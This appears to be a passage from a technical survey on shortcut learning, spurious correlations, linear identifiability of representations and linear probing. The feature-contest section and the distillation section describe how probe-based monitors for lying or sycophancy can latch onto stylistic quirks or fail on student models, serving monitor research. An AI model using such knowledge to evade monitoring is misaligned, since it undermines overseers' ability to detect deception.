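When the environments barely differ, or there is only one, the training data do little to favour the core feature. In Waterbirds, the background contradicts the label in only 240 of the 4,795 training images. A large network can reach zero training loss by recognising birds, or by recognising scenery and memorising those 240 exceptions. Both solutions have the same loss, so which one the network learns depends on how the training algorithm searches the possible solutions.

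Accuracy on new data from the same source is not enough to determine which of two correlated features a network will use, because of the tradeoff in the earlier linear example. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves this tradeoff for high-dimensional regression.

### Simplicity bias

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple features before complex ones, and often keep relying on the simple ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias. Using this bias to predict which feature a network will use requires a measure of simplicity. Some measures count the straight segments needed to separate the classes, while others compare the noise in each feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, use the time gradient descent takes to learn the feature.

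The main example is parity. The input is a list of entries, each +1 or −1, and a parity feature is the product of a fixed subset of them. Learning time grows exponentially with the size of the subset, so the experimenter can set the difficulty. In a typical experiment, the core feature, a parity of ten entries, determines the label. The spurious feature, a parity of four other entries, agrees with the label on a fraction $L$ of the examples.

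The first gradient step already favours the spurious feature. With 21 entries in total and $L=0.9$, the formula of Qiu and colleagues gives the spurious entries a gradient about 16 times that of the core entries, both measured relative to irrelevant entries. The spurious gradient is proportional to $2L-1$, so it shrinks as the correlation weakens, but in this example it remains larger than the core gradient until $L$ falls to about 0.52.

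Qiu and colleagues also tested staircase features, which build up from easy parts to harder ones and have learning curves closer to those of real data. The network learned the core and spurious features at the same time rather than in two separate phases. Several repair methods use an early snapshot of the network to find examples where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label, but the snapshot identifies these examples poorly when the network learns both features together.

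### The maximum margin and the cost of memorising

Once a linear classifier separates its training data perfectly, gradient descent on the usual classification loss keeps changing the weights. Their direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. An equivalent description is the smallest weight vector that gets every example right by a fixed margin:

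$$\min_w \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to explain why larger models can do worse on minority groups. The paper's model has one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. With enough noise features, each training example has a direction that it shares with almost no other example. The model can memorise an example by placing weight along its direction, which corrects that example and hardly affects any other. Each correction adds to $\|w\|^2$, so the solution with the smallest norm tends to memorise few examples.

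The Waterbirds counts show how this can go wrong. Suppose the available measure of bird shape misreads 10% of the images. A classifier based on shape must then memorise about 480 images, compared with 240 for one based on the background. If the measure misread only 2%, the shape classifier would have to memorise 96, fewer than the background classifier. These counts are only a rough guide because the true solution can mix the two features. Both the size of the minority and the noise in the core feature relative to the spurious one matter.

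Sagawa and colleagues' theorem covers an extreme case, with at most one minority example in about 2,000 and a spurious feature almost free of noise. Worst-group accuracy is at most one third when there are enough noise features, but exceeds three quarters when there are none and training gives every group equal weight.

Their experiments used the same weighting. On CelebA, the narrowest version of a small image network reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while versions wide enough to fit the training set perfectly fell below 40%, even as average accuracy improved. On Waterbirds, the best model used 90 random features and reached 73.4%, while models that fitted the training data perfectly reached 57.6% at best. Weighting stops helping once models are large enough to fit the training data perfectly, because the maximum-margin solution is the same whatever the weights. Discarding majority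 examples changes the solution because it leaves fewer examples that a shape-based classifier would have to memorise. A large CelebA model trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data reached 84.9%.

Larger networks lost the benefit of weighting, but under standard training, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size. This finding is therefore narrower than a claim that bigger networks rely more on shortcuts.

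### How the spurious feature slows the core feature

The margin argument describes where training ends up, given enough time. Qiu and colleagues ask what happens on the way. Let the core feature $f_c$ and the spurious feature $f_s$ each be +1 or −1, let the label equal $f_c$, and let the two agree on a share $L$ of the examples. Suppose the network has so far learned only the spurious feature, so that its output is $m f_s$. It then assigns probability $\phi(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ to the label that the spurious feature indicates, and the average loss is

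$$-L\log\phi(m)-(1-L)\log\big(1-\phi(m)\big)$$

This is smallest when $\phi(m)=L$, which gives the log-odds

$$m=\log\frac{L}{1-L}$$

For $L=0.95$, the log-odds are $\log 19 = 2.94$. The network is 95% confident in the label correlated with the background, and it is right 95% of the time. Its loss is 0.20, compared with 0.69 for giving each label a probability of 50%, so using the core feature can reduce the loss by at most another 0.20.

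The gradient from each example is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. That probability is 0.05 where the features agree and 0.95 where they disagree. The total push towards the core feature is therefore 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. If the spurious feature had no correlation with the label, every example would start at probability 0.5 and the total would be 0.5. The ratio of the two is 0.19, or in general

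$$\frac{2L(1-L)}{1/2}=4L(1-L)$$

| Share $L$ on which the features agree | Log-odds | Factor $4L(1-L)$ | Times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.04 | 25 |

The derivation assumes unlimited data and a core feature that determines the label exactly. It also splits the network into two parts. One part has already learned the best spurious output and holds it steady, while the other outputs roughly zero and is about to learn the core feature.

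The factor therefore applies at the start of core learning and overstates the delay later. If we let the spurious part adjust as the core part becomes more confident, the factor rises from 0.19 towards its square root, 0.44, and the spurious output falls from 2.94 towards half that, 1.47. Qiu and colleagues write that the spurious output tends to zero, but their own loss formula gives half the log-odds. A network can thus learn the core feature very well and still give weight to the spurious one.

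In their experiments on two-layer networks, the time needed to learn the core feature hardly changed until $L$ reached about 0.8, and then rose steeply. The last column of the table follows much the same pattern. With unlimited data, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly even at $L=0.99$, but with limited data the delay reduced accuracy. One test used images that combined a cat or dog (the core feature) with a truck or car (the spurious feature). Accuracy on balanced data was about 85% when the two features were unrelated and 69% at $L=0.95$.

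Networks pretrained on ImageNet were much less sensitive to both the strength and the simplicity of the spurious feature, presumably because they could already represent the core feature. On Waterbirds, a network that started from random weights failed to learn to recognize the birds at all. The formula therefore predicts feature use better when a network is trained from scratch than when it is fine-tuned.

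### The learning rate can change the outcome

Neither account covers the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, in much detail. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied it while keeping the data and the network fixed. In their Colored MNIST, colour conflicts with the digit in 2.5% of the training images, and there is no label noise. Each Double MNIST image shows two digits, and the brighter one is the spurious feature. Each MNIST-CIFAR image joins a photograph to a digit, and the digit is the spurious feature. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates tried, on test data where the spurious feature is unrelated to the label. The CelebA figures are for the worst group.

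| Data and network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST, ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| CelebA, pretrained Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Higher learning rates generally gave better results until training became unstable. On Colored MNIST the range was much wider for larger networks, so comparing network sizes at a single learning rate can be misleading.

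Barsbey and colleagues attribute the gain to confident mistakes. Large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly while it still follows the spurious feature, so the examples that contradict the feature come to dominate the loss. In the earlier example with $L=0.95$, the contradicting 5% of examples supply half of the gradient at an output of 2.94, and their effect on the spurious weight cancels that of the other 95%. If large steps push the output to 5.89, the contradicting examples supply 95% of the gradient, so the net effect is to reduce the spurious weight.

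Across their data sets, test accuracy was higher when contradicting examples reached a larger peak share of the loss during training. This correlation supports the explanation but does not show that the confident mistakes caused the improvement. Their analysis assumes that the core part of the network is stable while the spurious part keeps changing, whereas Qiu and colleagues assume the reverse. Both assumptions could be right at different learning rates. In a ResNet18 trained on Colored MNIST at a high rate, nearly all neurons that responded mainly to the digit continued to do so after the first ten or so steps, while those that responded mainly to colour often switched.

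A competing explanation is that large steps steer the network away from the maximum-margin solution and towards one with equal margins for all examples. If so, the average losses on agreeing and contradicting examples should be closer together at high learning rates. Barsbey and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST and found that the losses were closer at low learning rates instead.

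Tuning other settings can produce similar gains. On Colored MNIST with a ResNet18, tuning the batch size, the momentum or a penalty on large weights raised the best accuracy to between 89.7% and 91.2%, compared with 92.2% for tuning the learning rate. Combining a high learning rate with the weight penalty raised it to 94.3%. Researchers who report an improvement over standard training should therefore tune these settings for that baseline too.

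### Shortcut strength in small language models

In the ACL student workshop paper *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) studied how the share of examples with a shortcut affects fine-tuned language models. The models were Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with about a billion parameters each. In one task, they classified film reviews as positive or negative, and a chosen share of the training reviews had a formatting cue, with negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case.

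Without the cue in training, Llama classified 93.2% of unmodified reviews correctly and Gemma 91.8%. When 99% of the training reviews contained the cue, Llama's accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than guessing, and Gemma's fell to 60.2%. Most of the drop came as the share of reviews with the cue rose from 95% to 99%. Over that range, Llama's accuracy gap between reviews with and without the cue grew from 17.8 points to 51.

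Two other shortcuts did less harm. One put "Speaker 1:" before positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. The other was word overlap, which occurs naturally in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often wrongly treat sentences that share many words as agreeing. At 99%, Gemma still scored 84.2% without the speaker cue and 82.3% on pairs where word overlap did not help.

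Singh proposes the angle between two linear probes as a warning sign. One probe predicts the label from the model's activations, the other predicts the shortcut, and the measure is the absolute cosine between their weight vectors:

$$\frac{|w_c\cdot w_s|}{\|w_c\|\,\|w_s\|}$$

For the capitals cue, the final values were 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma, or angles of about 74 and 77 degrees. For the speaker cue, the values were below 0.01, so the angles were almost 90 degrees, although a probe could still detect the speaker nearly perfectly. If the probes track the intended concepts, which needs separate testing, the angle may be more informative than whether a probe can detect the shortcut.

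The evidence for this is thin. In the experiment that varied the share, Llama's gap for the speaker cue was 30 points, twice its gap for word overlap, even though the speaker cue is supposed to be the harmless case. Llama's accuracy at a 99% capitals share was 49.0% in that experiment and 69.6% in another. Singh also trained the models with a penalty on the alignment between the two directions and reports improvements of exactly 10.0 points in four cases, which four separate training runs would be unlikely to produce. The plots offered as a check across random seeds are labelled "illustrative". The results for the penalty need independent replication before anyone relies on it.

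### Contests between text features

A more direct way to find out which feature a model will use is to train it on data where two features always agree, then test it on data where they differ. At $L=1$ the slowdown factor is zero, so once a network has fully learned one feature, learning the other does not improve its fit to the training data. An August 2026 study used this method on 37 text features, including language, tone, capital letters, lying and sycophancy.

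Each contest uses a two-by-two grid. For language against code, the training classes are Spanish code and English prose. The test passages are Spanish prose and English code, which show whether the classifier has learned to separate Spanish from English or code from prose. The 37 features gave 663 usable pairs. The researchers trained on each pair in both directions (for example, also on English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. A language model wrote the passages, and another checked that each had the intended features.

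The researchers either fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, or trained a linear probe on its activations. They measured the winner's margin in log-odds, averaged over the two kinds of test passage, and fitted one strength score $s$ per feature so that

$$\text{margin of } A \text{ over } B\ \approx\ s_A-s_B$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way. If one feature has a strength of 6 and the other 2, the predicted margin is 4, or odds of about 55 to 1. The researchers tested the scores by leaving out one pair at a time and predicting its result from the rest:

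| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on held-out pairs (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Correct winner | 92.4% | 96.5% |

Language and leetspeak, in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. A monitor trained on lies that all share a stylistic quirk is therefore likely to learn the quirk. Exaggerating the lies until every sentence was false did little to help the probes. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the safety features became stronger under fine-tuning, but only harmfulness gained much.

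For probes, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Let $a$ be the average change in the activations when the first feature switches on, and $b$ the change for the second. A simple probe trained on passages with both features against passages with neither points along $a+b$. A passage with only the first feature lies at $(a-b)/2$ from the centre, so its score is

$$\tfrac12(a-b)\cdot(a+b)=\tfrac12\big(\|a\|^2-\|b\|^2\big)$$

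When two features are correlated, a probe uses the one that moves the activations further. This rule works much less well for fine-tuning. The feature rankings for probes and fine-tuned classifiers agree only loosely (rank correlation 0.63), so a probe is an unreliable way to predict what a fine-tuned classifier will learn.

When the prompt named and described the intended feature, fine-tuned models usually shifted towards it, including in most cases where they had favoured the other feature, but probes barely changed. The instruction changed the model's answer but had little effect on how the model represented the passage.

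A single score per feature cannot always predict which feature a network will use. The fine-tuned model learned mood when the researchers paired confident passages with happy ones and hedged passages with sad ones, but it learned confidence when they reversed the pairing. They could not explain the difference. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of fine-tuning runs gave the same answer to nearly every passage.

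The researchers report that an automated system carried out most of the experiments and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The main author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The greatest worry is the generated passages, which received only spot checks. Good predictions on held-out pairs do not remove that worry, because a flaw in how the passages express a feature would affect every contest involving that feature.

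Breaking the perfect agreement between the two features often helped the network use the weaker one. Adding one of the two missing kinds of passage to the training data, labelled by the intended feature, gave correct results on the other kind in 69% of cases. This method failed consistently when the strength gap exceeded about 12.7, mostly for lying and other safety features. In a related test with scattered counterexamples, the result depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the data. The slowdown formula depends only on the share, but it assumes unlimited data. For a data set of ordinary size, counting the counterexamples is at least as informative as computing $L$.

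## Working out what a linear last layer reveals about a representation

The contests show which feature a classifier relies on, but not how its representation stores the features. The classifier's probabilities give some information about that. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two networks assign the same probabilities on every input, and there are enough classes, an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other. The theorem applies to language models as well as image classifiers, because a language model picks the next token (a word or part of a word) the way a classifier picks a class.

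### From equal probabilities to a linear map

Let $w_y$ be the row of the last layer $W$ that belongs to class $y$. A network with a $d$-dimensional representation $h(x)$ gives class $y$ the probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_y\cdot h(x))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(w_{y'}\cdot h(x))}$$

A second network has a representation $h'(x)$ and class vectors $w'_y$, also in $d$ dimensions, but its earlier layers can be different. Suppose that, for every input, each class has the same probability under both networks.

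First, choose a reference class 0 and take the logarithm of each class's probability relative to it. The denominator is the same for all classes, so it cancels:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(0\mid x)}=(w_y-w_0)\cdot h(x)$$

The left side is equal for the two networks, so the right side must be too:

$$(w_y-w_0)\cdot h(x)=(w'_y-w'_0)\cdot h'(x)$$

Now pick $d$ classes other than the reference. Put their difference vectors $w_y-w_0$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $L$, and do the same for the second network to get $L'$. The $d$ equations become one:

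$$L^{\top}h(x)=L'^{\top}h'(x)$$

If the difference vectors in each network point in $d$ independent directions, both matrices have inverses, and

$$h'(x)=A\,h(x),\qquad A=(L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}$$

The matrix $A$ is the same for every input, which completes the proof. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement of independent directions the diversity condition. If the last layers also have bias terms, the same steps give a linear map plus a constant shift.

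This holds even if the networks are inaccurate, because the proof requires only that they agree with each other. It therefore establishes near-identifiability but doesn't show that the networks recover the true concepts.

### Three classes in two dimensions

Two networks classify photographs as sparrows, gulls or ducks, with sparrow as the reference class. The table shows each network's class vectors and its scores for one photograph, which the first network represents as $h=(2,1)$ and the second as $h'=(1,1)$.

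| Class | $w_y$ | Score | $w'_y$ | Score | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 9.0% |
| Gull | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 1) | 3 | 66.5% |
| Duck | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 24.5% |

The second network's scores are all one point higher, which does not affect the probabilities. Its difference vectors are (1, 1) for gull and (0, 1) for duck, while those of the first network are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The formula gives

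$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and $A$ does turn (2, 1) into (1, 1). (The text of Roeder and colleagues leaves out the transpose when it names $A$, although the equation above it is correct. Without the transpose the result here would be (2, −1), which gives the wrong probabilities.)

The first coordinate of the second network is the gull evidence minus the duck evidence, so someone inspecting individual coordinates would describe the two networks differently. But a linear probe carries over. If $v\cdot h(x)$ predicts a concept in the first network, a probe with weights $(A^{-1})^{\top}v$ makes the same prediction in the second.

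The angle between two probes can differ between networks that make identical predictions. Probes for the two coordinates of $h$ are perpendicular in the first network, but the matching probes in the second are (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The cosine that Singh proposed as a warning sign of shortcut use would therefore be 0 in the first network and 0.71 in the second.

### K classes fix at most K − 1 directions

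With $K$ classes there are only $K-1$ differences from the reference class, so the probabilities can determine at most $K-1$ directions of the representation. A Waterbirds network has two classes, so the only identified quantity is the log-odds of "waterbird", and the labels do not determine the other 2,047 of its 2,048 dimensions. The log-odds is a single number per image that combines whatever evidence the network takes from the bird and the scenery.

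More classes constrain more of the representation. The 1,000 ImageNet classes can fix up to 999 of the 2,048 directions. Language models can fix a much larger share because they have more classes. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens, far more than its representation has dimensions.

### Linear properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, worked out what remains true without the diversity condition, and for networks with different numbers of dimensions. Let $P_F$ be the projection onto the space that the representations span, and $P_G$ the projection onto the space that the class differences span. The scores depend only on the part of $h(x)$ that lies in the subspace

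$$\mathcal M=\mathrm{Im}(P_F P_G)$$

The dimension of $\mathcal M$ is the model's effective complexity. Two models give the same probabilities if and only if they have the same effective complexity and the parts of their representations and class vectors that affect the scores differ only by invertible linear maps.

The rest of the representation can change in any way without affecting the probabilities, just as the appended quantity with zero weight can in Sevetlidis's argument. If a network has three dimensions but all its class differences lie in one plane, a two-dimensional network could produce the same probabilities.

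This result determines which linear properties of a language model depend only on its probabilities. One such property concerns a text followed by a question, such as "Is the text written in English?" In some models, the part of the representation after the question that matters for the answer is a linear function of the representation of the text alone, plus a constant. A linear probe on the text's representation can then reproduce the odds of "yes" against "no" that the model gives after the question, even if the model's answer is wrong. Marconato and colleagues prove that if one model has this property, and the property involves only directions that affect the probabilities, then every model with the same distribution has it too.

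Equivalent models are less certain to share parallel directions. In many language models, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest". Within the part of the space that affects the scores, vectors are parallel when the log-ratio of the first pair's probabilities is a fixed multiple of the second pair's in every context, so all equivalent models share the pattern. Outside that part, the vectors can point anywhere. Yet researchers often see the pattern in plots of whole representations, where large distortions would hide it. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold in these models, or that training tends to produce representations with little distortion.

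### Recovering the true factors

A theorem about true concepts needs an assumption about how the data arise. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) assumes that each input comes from a hidden vector $z$ of length 1, whose entries are the true factors. Each class has a centre $v_y$, and the hidden vectors of its examples scatter around that centre with density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,v_y\cdot z)$, where a larger $\kappa$ means a tighter cluster. The paper also assumes that different hidden vectors always produce different inputs.

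If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(0\mid x)}=\kappa\,(v_y-v_0)\cdot z$$

This has the same form as the first equation in the proof, with $z$ as the representation and $\kappa v_y$ as the class vectors, so the process that generates the data takes the place of the second network. A classifier that learns the true probabilities must have $h(x)=Az$ if the class centres differ in enough independent directions.

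In simulations with 5 factors and 100 classes, a linear regression on the learned representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors. It explained 82.1% with 20 factors, and 65.5% with 5 factors in very tight clusters ($\kappa=50$). Both of these cases satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the shortfall must come from limited data or imperfect training.

The image tests are less informative about the theorem. In one, networks learned to classify objects in computer-generated images, and a linear readout then predicted other factors, such as position and size. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes, the correlation between predicted and true position was 0.99. But dSprites has only three shapes, so its labels fix at most two directions. Every shape also appears at every position, so the labels contain no information about position. The network must have retained position for some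 other reason, and predicting it from the raw pixels already gave a correlation of 0.92.

People annotated the photographs in ImageNet-X with factors such as pose and lighting, and linear readouts mostly predicted these factors better than chance. Reizinger and colleagues take the presence of shape information as a sign that standard training may reduce shortcut learning. The earlier Waterbirds results count against that inference and are consistent with the theory. If most waterbirds in the training data are on water, the scenery is one of the factors in $z$ and the centre of the waterbird class lies towards water, so a classifier that recovers both the bird and the scenery will still use the scenery.

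### Language models and the log-posteriors of concepts

For text, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of discrete concepts $c$, such as topic, tense or sentiment, generates both the context $x$ and the next token. The concepts can depend on one another in any way. Under further conditions, a model that predicts the next token perfectly has a representation close to

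$$h(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(c=c_i\mid x)\big]_i+b$$

The bracket is a list of log-posteriors, one for each possible combination of concept values. A log-posterior is the logarithm of a combination's probability given the context. With ten two-valued concepts, the list has 1,024 entries. The matrix $A$, which may not be invertible, mixes the entries, and $b$ is a constant.

Besides diversity, the theorem requires that the context and next token together almost determine the concepts, and that the tokens used in the proof imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts. The class vectors of these tokens must therefore differ in every direction of the representation, even though the tokens reveal nearly the same information about the concepts. It is unclear how closely a real vocabulary fits this description.

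Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in a single concept. For each pair, they computed the difference between the two representations and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sides apart. In the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models, each classifier aligned with its own concept's difference vector and much less with the others. The alignment with its own vector is nearly automatic, because the classifier learned from the same pairs that defined the vector. The weaker alignment with the others shows that the 27 concepts have distinct directions, which many other theories would also predict.

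### Why a posterior contains the training correlations

A posterior combines the evidence in the input with how often the concepts occur together in the training data. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 95% of each appear on the matching background. In a new photograph, the background is unmistakable, and the bird's shape is ten times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird.

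- On water, the odds of a waterbird are 10 × 19 = 190 to 1, or 99.5%.
- In a forest, they are 10 to 19, or 34%.
- If birds and backgrounds were unrelated, they would be 10 to 1 in both cases, or 91%.

The factor of 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%, and its logarithm is the 2.94 from the slowdown calculation. Both posteriors are correct for the training data. A representation that let us read off the exact log-posterior of "waterbird" would satisfy the most demanding identifiability theorem, but a classifier that used it would still call this bird a landbird in the forest. Very clear evidence from the bird can outweigh the background, though the background still shifts the log-odds.

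The theorem of Liu and colleagues leaves a way around this because its list includes combinations of concepts, such as "waterbird on water" and "landbird on water". If the bird and the scenery provide separate evidence in the image, the scenery evidence is the same for both combinations and cancels when we subtract one log-posterior from the other. The difference is $\log 10+\log 19$ for this bird in front of any scenery. A last layer that computed this difference would respond only to the bird, apart from a constant that a bias term can remove. This is one reason refitting the last layer can help. Whether a given network allows this depends on $A$, since compressing a very long list into a few thousand dimensions may erase the difference.

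### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

All these theorems assume that the probabilities match exactly, which in effect requires unlimited data and perfect training. Real networks do not achieve this, and Marconato and colleagues note that language models could not do so even in principle, because these models give a nonzero probability to every sequence of tokens, including sequences that never occur in real text.

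*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' probabilities does not guarantee that their representations are nearly linearly related. The KL divergence, the usual measure of closeness, is the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Standard training reduces the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model.

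The problem arises because KL divergence weights each class's log-ratio by the class's probability. Suppose two models both assign 99.9% probability to "cat" for a photograph. One gives "dog" 0.09% and "ship" 0.01%, and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence between them is only 0.0018, but the log-ratio of dog to ship is 2.2 in one model and −2.2 in the other. The proof of linear identifiability relies on all such log-ratios, including those between classes with almost no probability.

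Nielsen and colleagues turned this into a general construction. They arranged one cluster of inputs per class around a circle and permuted the clusters in the second model. As they lengthened the class vectors, both models became more confident and the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other and 0 when they have no linear relation, never rose above 0.001. By the same argument, two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to zero training loss even though no linear map connects their representations. Nielsen and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues alone to predict what trained networks will learn.

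They also found a milder case in practice. Two networks with two-dimensional representations, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. One network placed the trucks between the cars and the ships, and the other placed them between the cars and the horses. The KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not close. The example shows that equal performance does not imply similar representations, which is weaker than the theorem.

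*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) does give a guarantee, using a different measure of closeness. The logit distance is the root mean square difference between the two models' class scores, after each model's scores are shifted to average zero for each input. It counts an unlikely class as much as a likely one. When the distance is small enough, the representations must be close to linearly related. The guarantee is weaker if the scores hardly vary in some direction.

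If neither model ever gives a class a probability below $\tau$, for some $\tau$ under 1/3, the KL divergence also limits the logit distance:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\ \le\ \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}$$

For $\tau=0.001$ the multiplier is about 191,000. A KL divergence of 0.001, which most people would call an excellent match, then guarantees only that the squared logit distance is below 191, so the bound has little practical use.

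This matters when developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", usually by minimising the KL divergence. On bird images with labelled attributes, the attributes stayed linearly separable in a student trained to match the teacher's scores, but linear probes for them had very low accuracy in a student trained on KL divergence. A probe-based monitor that works on the teacher may therefore fail on a student that gives almost the same answers.

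### How similar separately trained networks are

Although near-equality guarantees little, trained networks are often linearly similar. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting points on a simulated task with 18 classes and a two-dimensional representation. The mean canonical correlation nearly reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. In a harder task, matching the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 images, similarity increased with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

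They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The representations just before the last layer were more alike than those at three earlier points in the networks. This fits the theorem, which covers only the representation that the last layer receives.

Nielsen and colleagues found the same effect of size in simulations with 20 random starts per width. Wider networks learned more similar probabilities and representations, and varied less from run to run. These trends suggest that large, well-trained networks avoid the worst cases in the theory, but nobody has derived a guarantee from the trends.

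### Concept Component Analysis

Even where the log-posterior account holds, the unknown matrix $A$ mixes the concepts. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to undo this mixing without labels. They first derive a version of the theorem in which the list contains the log-posteriors of individual concepts instead of whole combinations of concepts. This version needs the stronger assumption that the context alone almost determines every concept.

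Recovering the list from $h(x)$ is not a well-defined problem, because many different lists and matrices give the same representation, especially when there are more concepts than dimensions. The method therefore looks for a solution in which few concepts are active at once. It has three steps:

1. A linear encoder followed by a normalisation step turns $h(x)$ into estimated log-posteriors $\hat z$.
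2. A linear decoder reconstructs $h(x)$ from $\hat z$.
3. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $g(\hat z)$, where $g$ is a smooth function that behaves like an exponential for negative inputs.

The main difference from sparse autoencoders, which penalise the features directly, is the function $g$. A log-posterior of 0 means a probability of 1, so pushing $\hat z$ itself towards zero would make the concepts more active.

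However, the argument for sparsity has a gap. The theorem's list includes every value of every concept, and the probabilities of a concept's values add up to 1. If each concept has two values and the context determines which one holds, half the entries are 1. The entries also have the same total for every input, so penalizing that total gives no particular reason to prefer the true posteriors.

Liu and colleagues trained the method on 200 million tokens of text and compared its features with supervised estimates of the log-posteriors for the same 27 concepts. The best version reached correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 across several small language models, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. They used the same 27 pairs to help choose its settings, but most settings scored between 0.72 and 0.74, so the choice probably made little difference. On 113 classification tasks with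 few training examples, its advantage was not statistically significant.

It also did better than sparse autoencoders on nearly all of 8 datasets with distribution shifts, which included random extra letters, translated text and names in reverse order. None of those shifts directly changes which concepts occur together, so the tests do not cover the waterbird in the forest. Even perfect unmixing would not solve that problem, because the log-posterior of a single concept already includes the evidence from the scenery, and one combination can no longer be subtracted from another when the list contains only individual concepts.

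## Testing whether a probe or sparse autoencoder has found the intended concept

Even if a representation is linearly identifiable, researchers still have to find the direction that corresponds to each concept. They can look for it with linear probes, which use labelled examples, or with sparse autoencoders, which don't need labels. In both cases a person names the direction, for example "waterbird" or "deception", and that name can be wrong even when the direction predicts the concept well.

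### The linear representation hypothesis

Probes and sparse autoencoders both rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted more than 600 papers that use the term, though not all in the same sense.

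The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has been refuted by counterexamples such as the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a failure for one feature or model does not rule out directions for others. A causal version uses pairs of inputs that differ in a single concept. It requires a direction that measures the concept and also changes it when added to the activations. The proofs for the causal version cover only the representation just before the last layer, so they do not justify probes in the middle of a network.

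Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is testable only if it names the model, the layer, the feature and the data. The choice of feature can greatly change a probe's accuracy. In OthelloGPT, a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

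### Training a linear probe

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the network and choose a layer.
2. Collect inputs with the concept and inputs without it. Drop examples from the larger set until the two are equal, so that guessing gives 50%.
3. Run the inputs through the network and record the activations $h(x)$.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the concept from $v\cdot h(x)+b$.
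5. Measure its accuracy on new inputs.

The vector $v$, scaled to length 1, is the estimated direction of the concept. Image researchers usually call it a concept activation vector.

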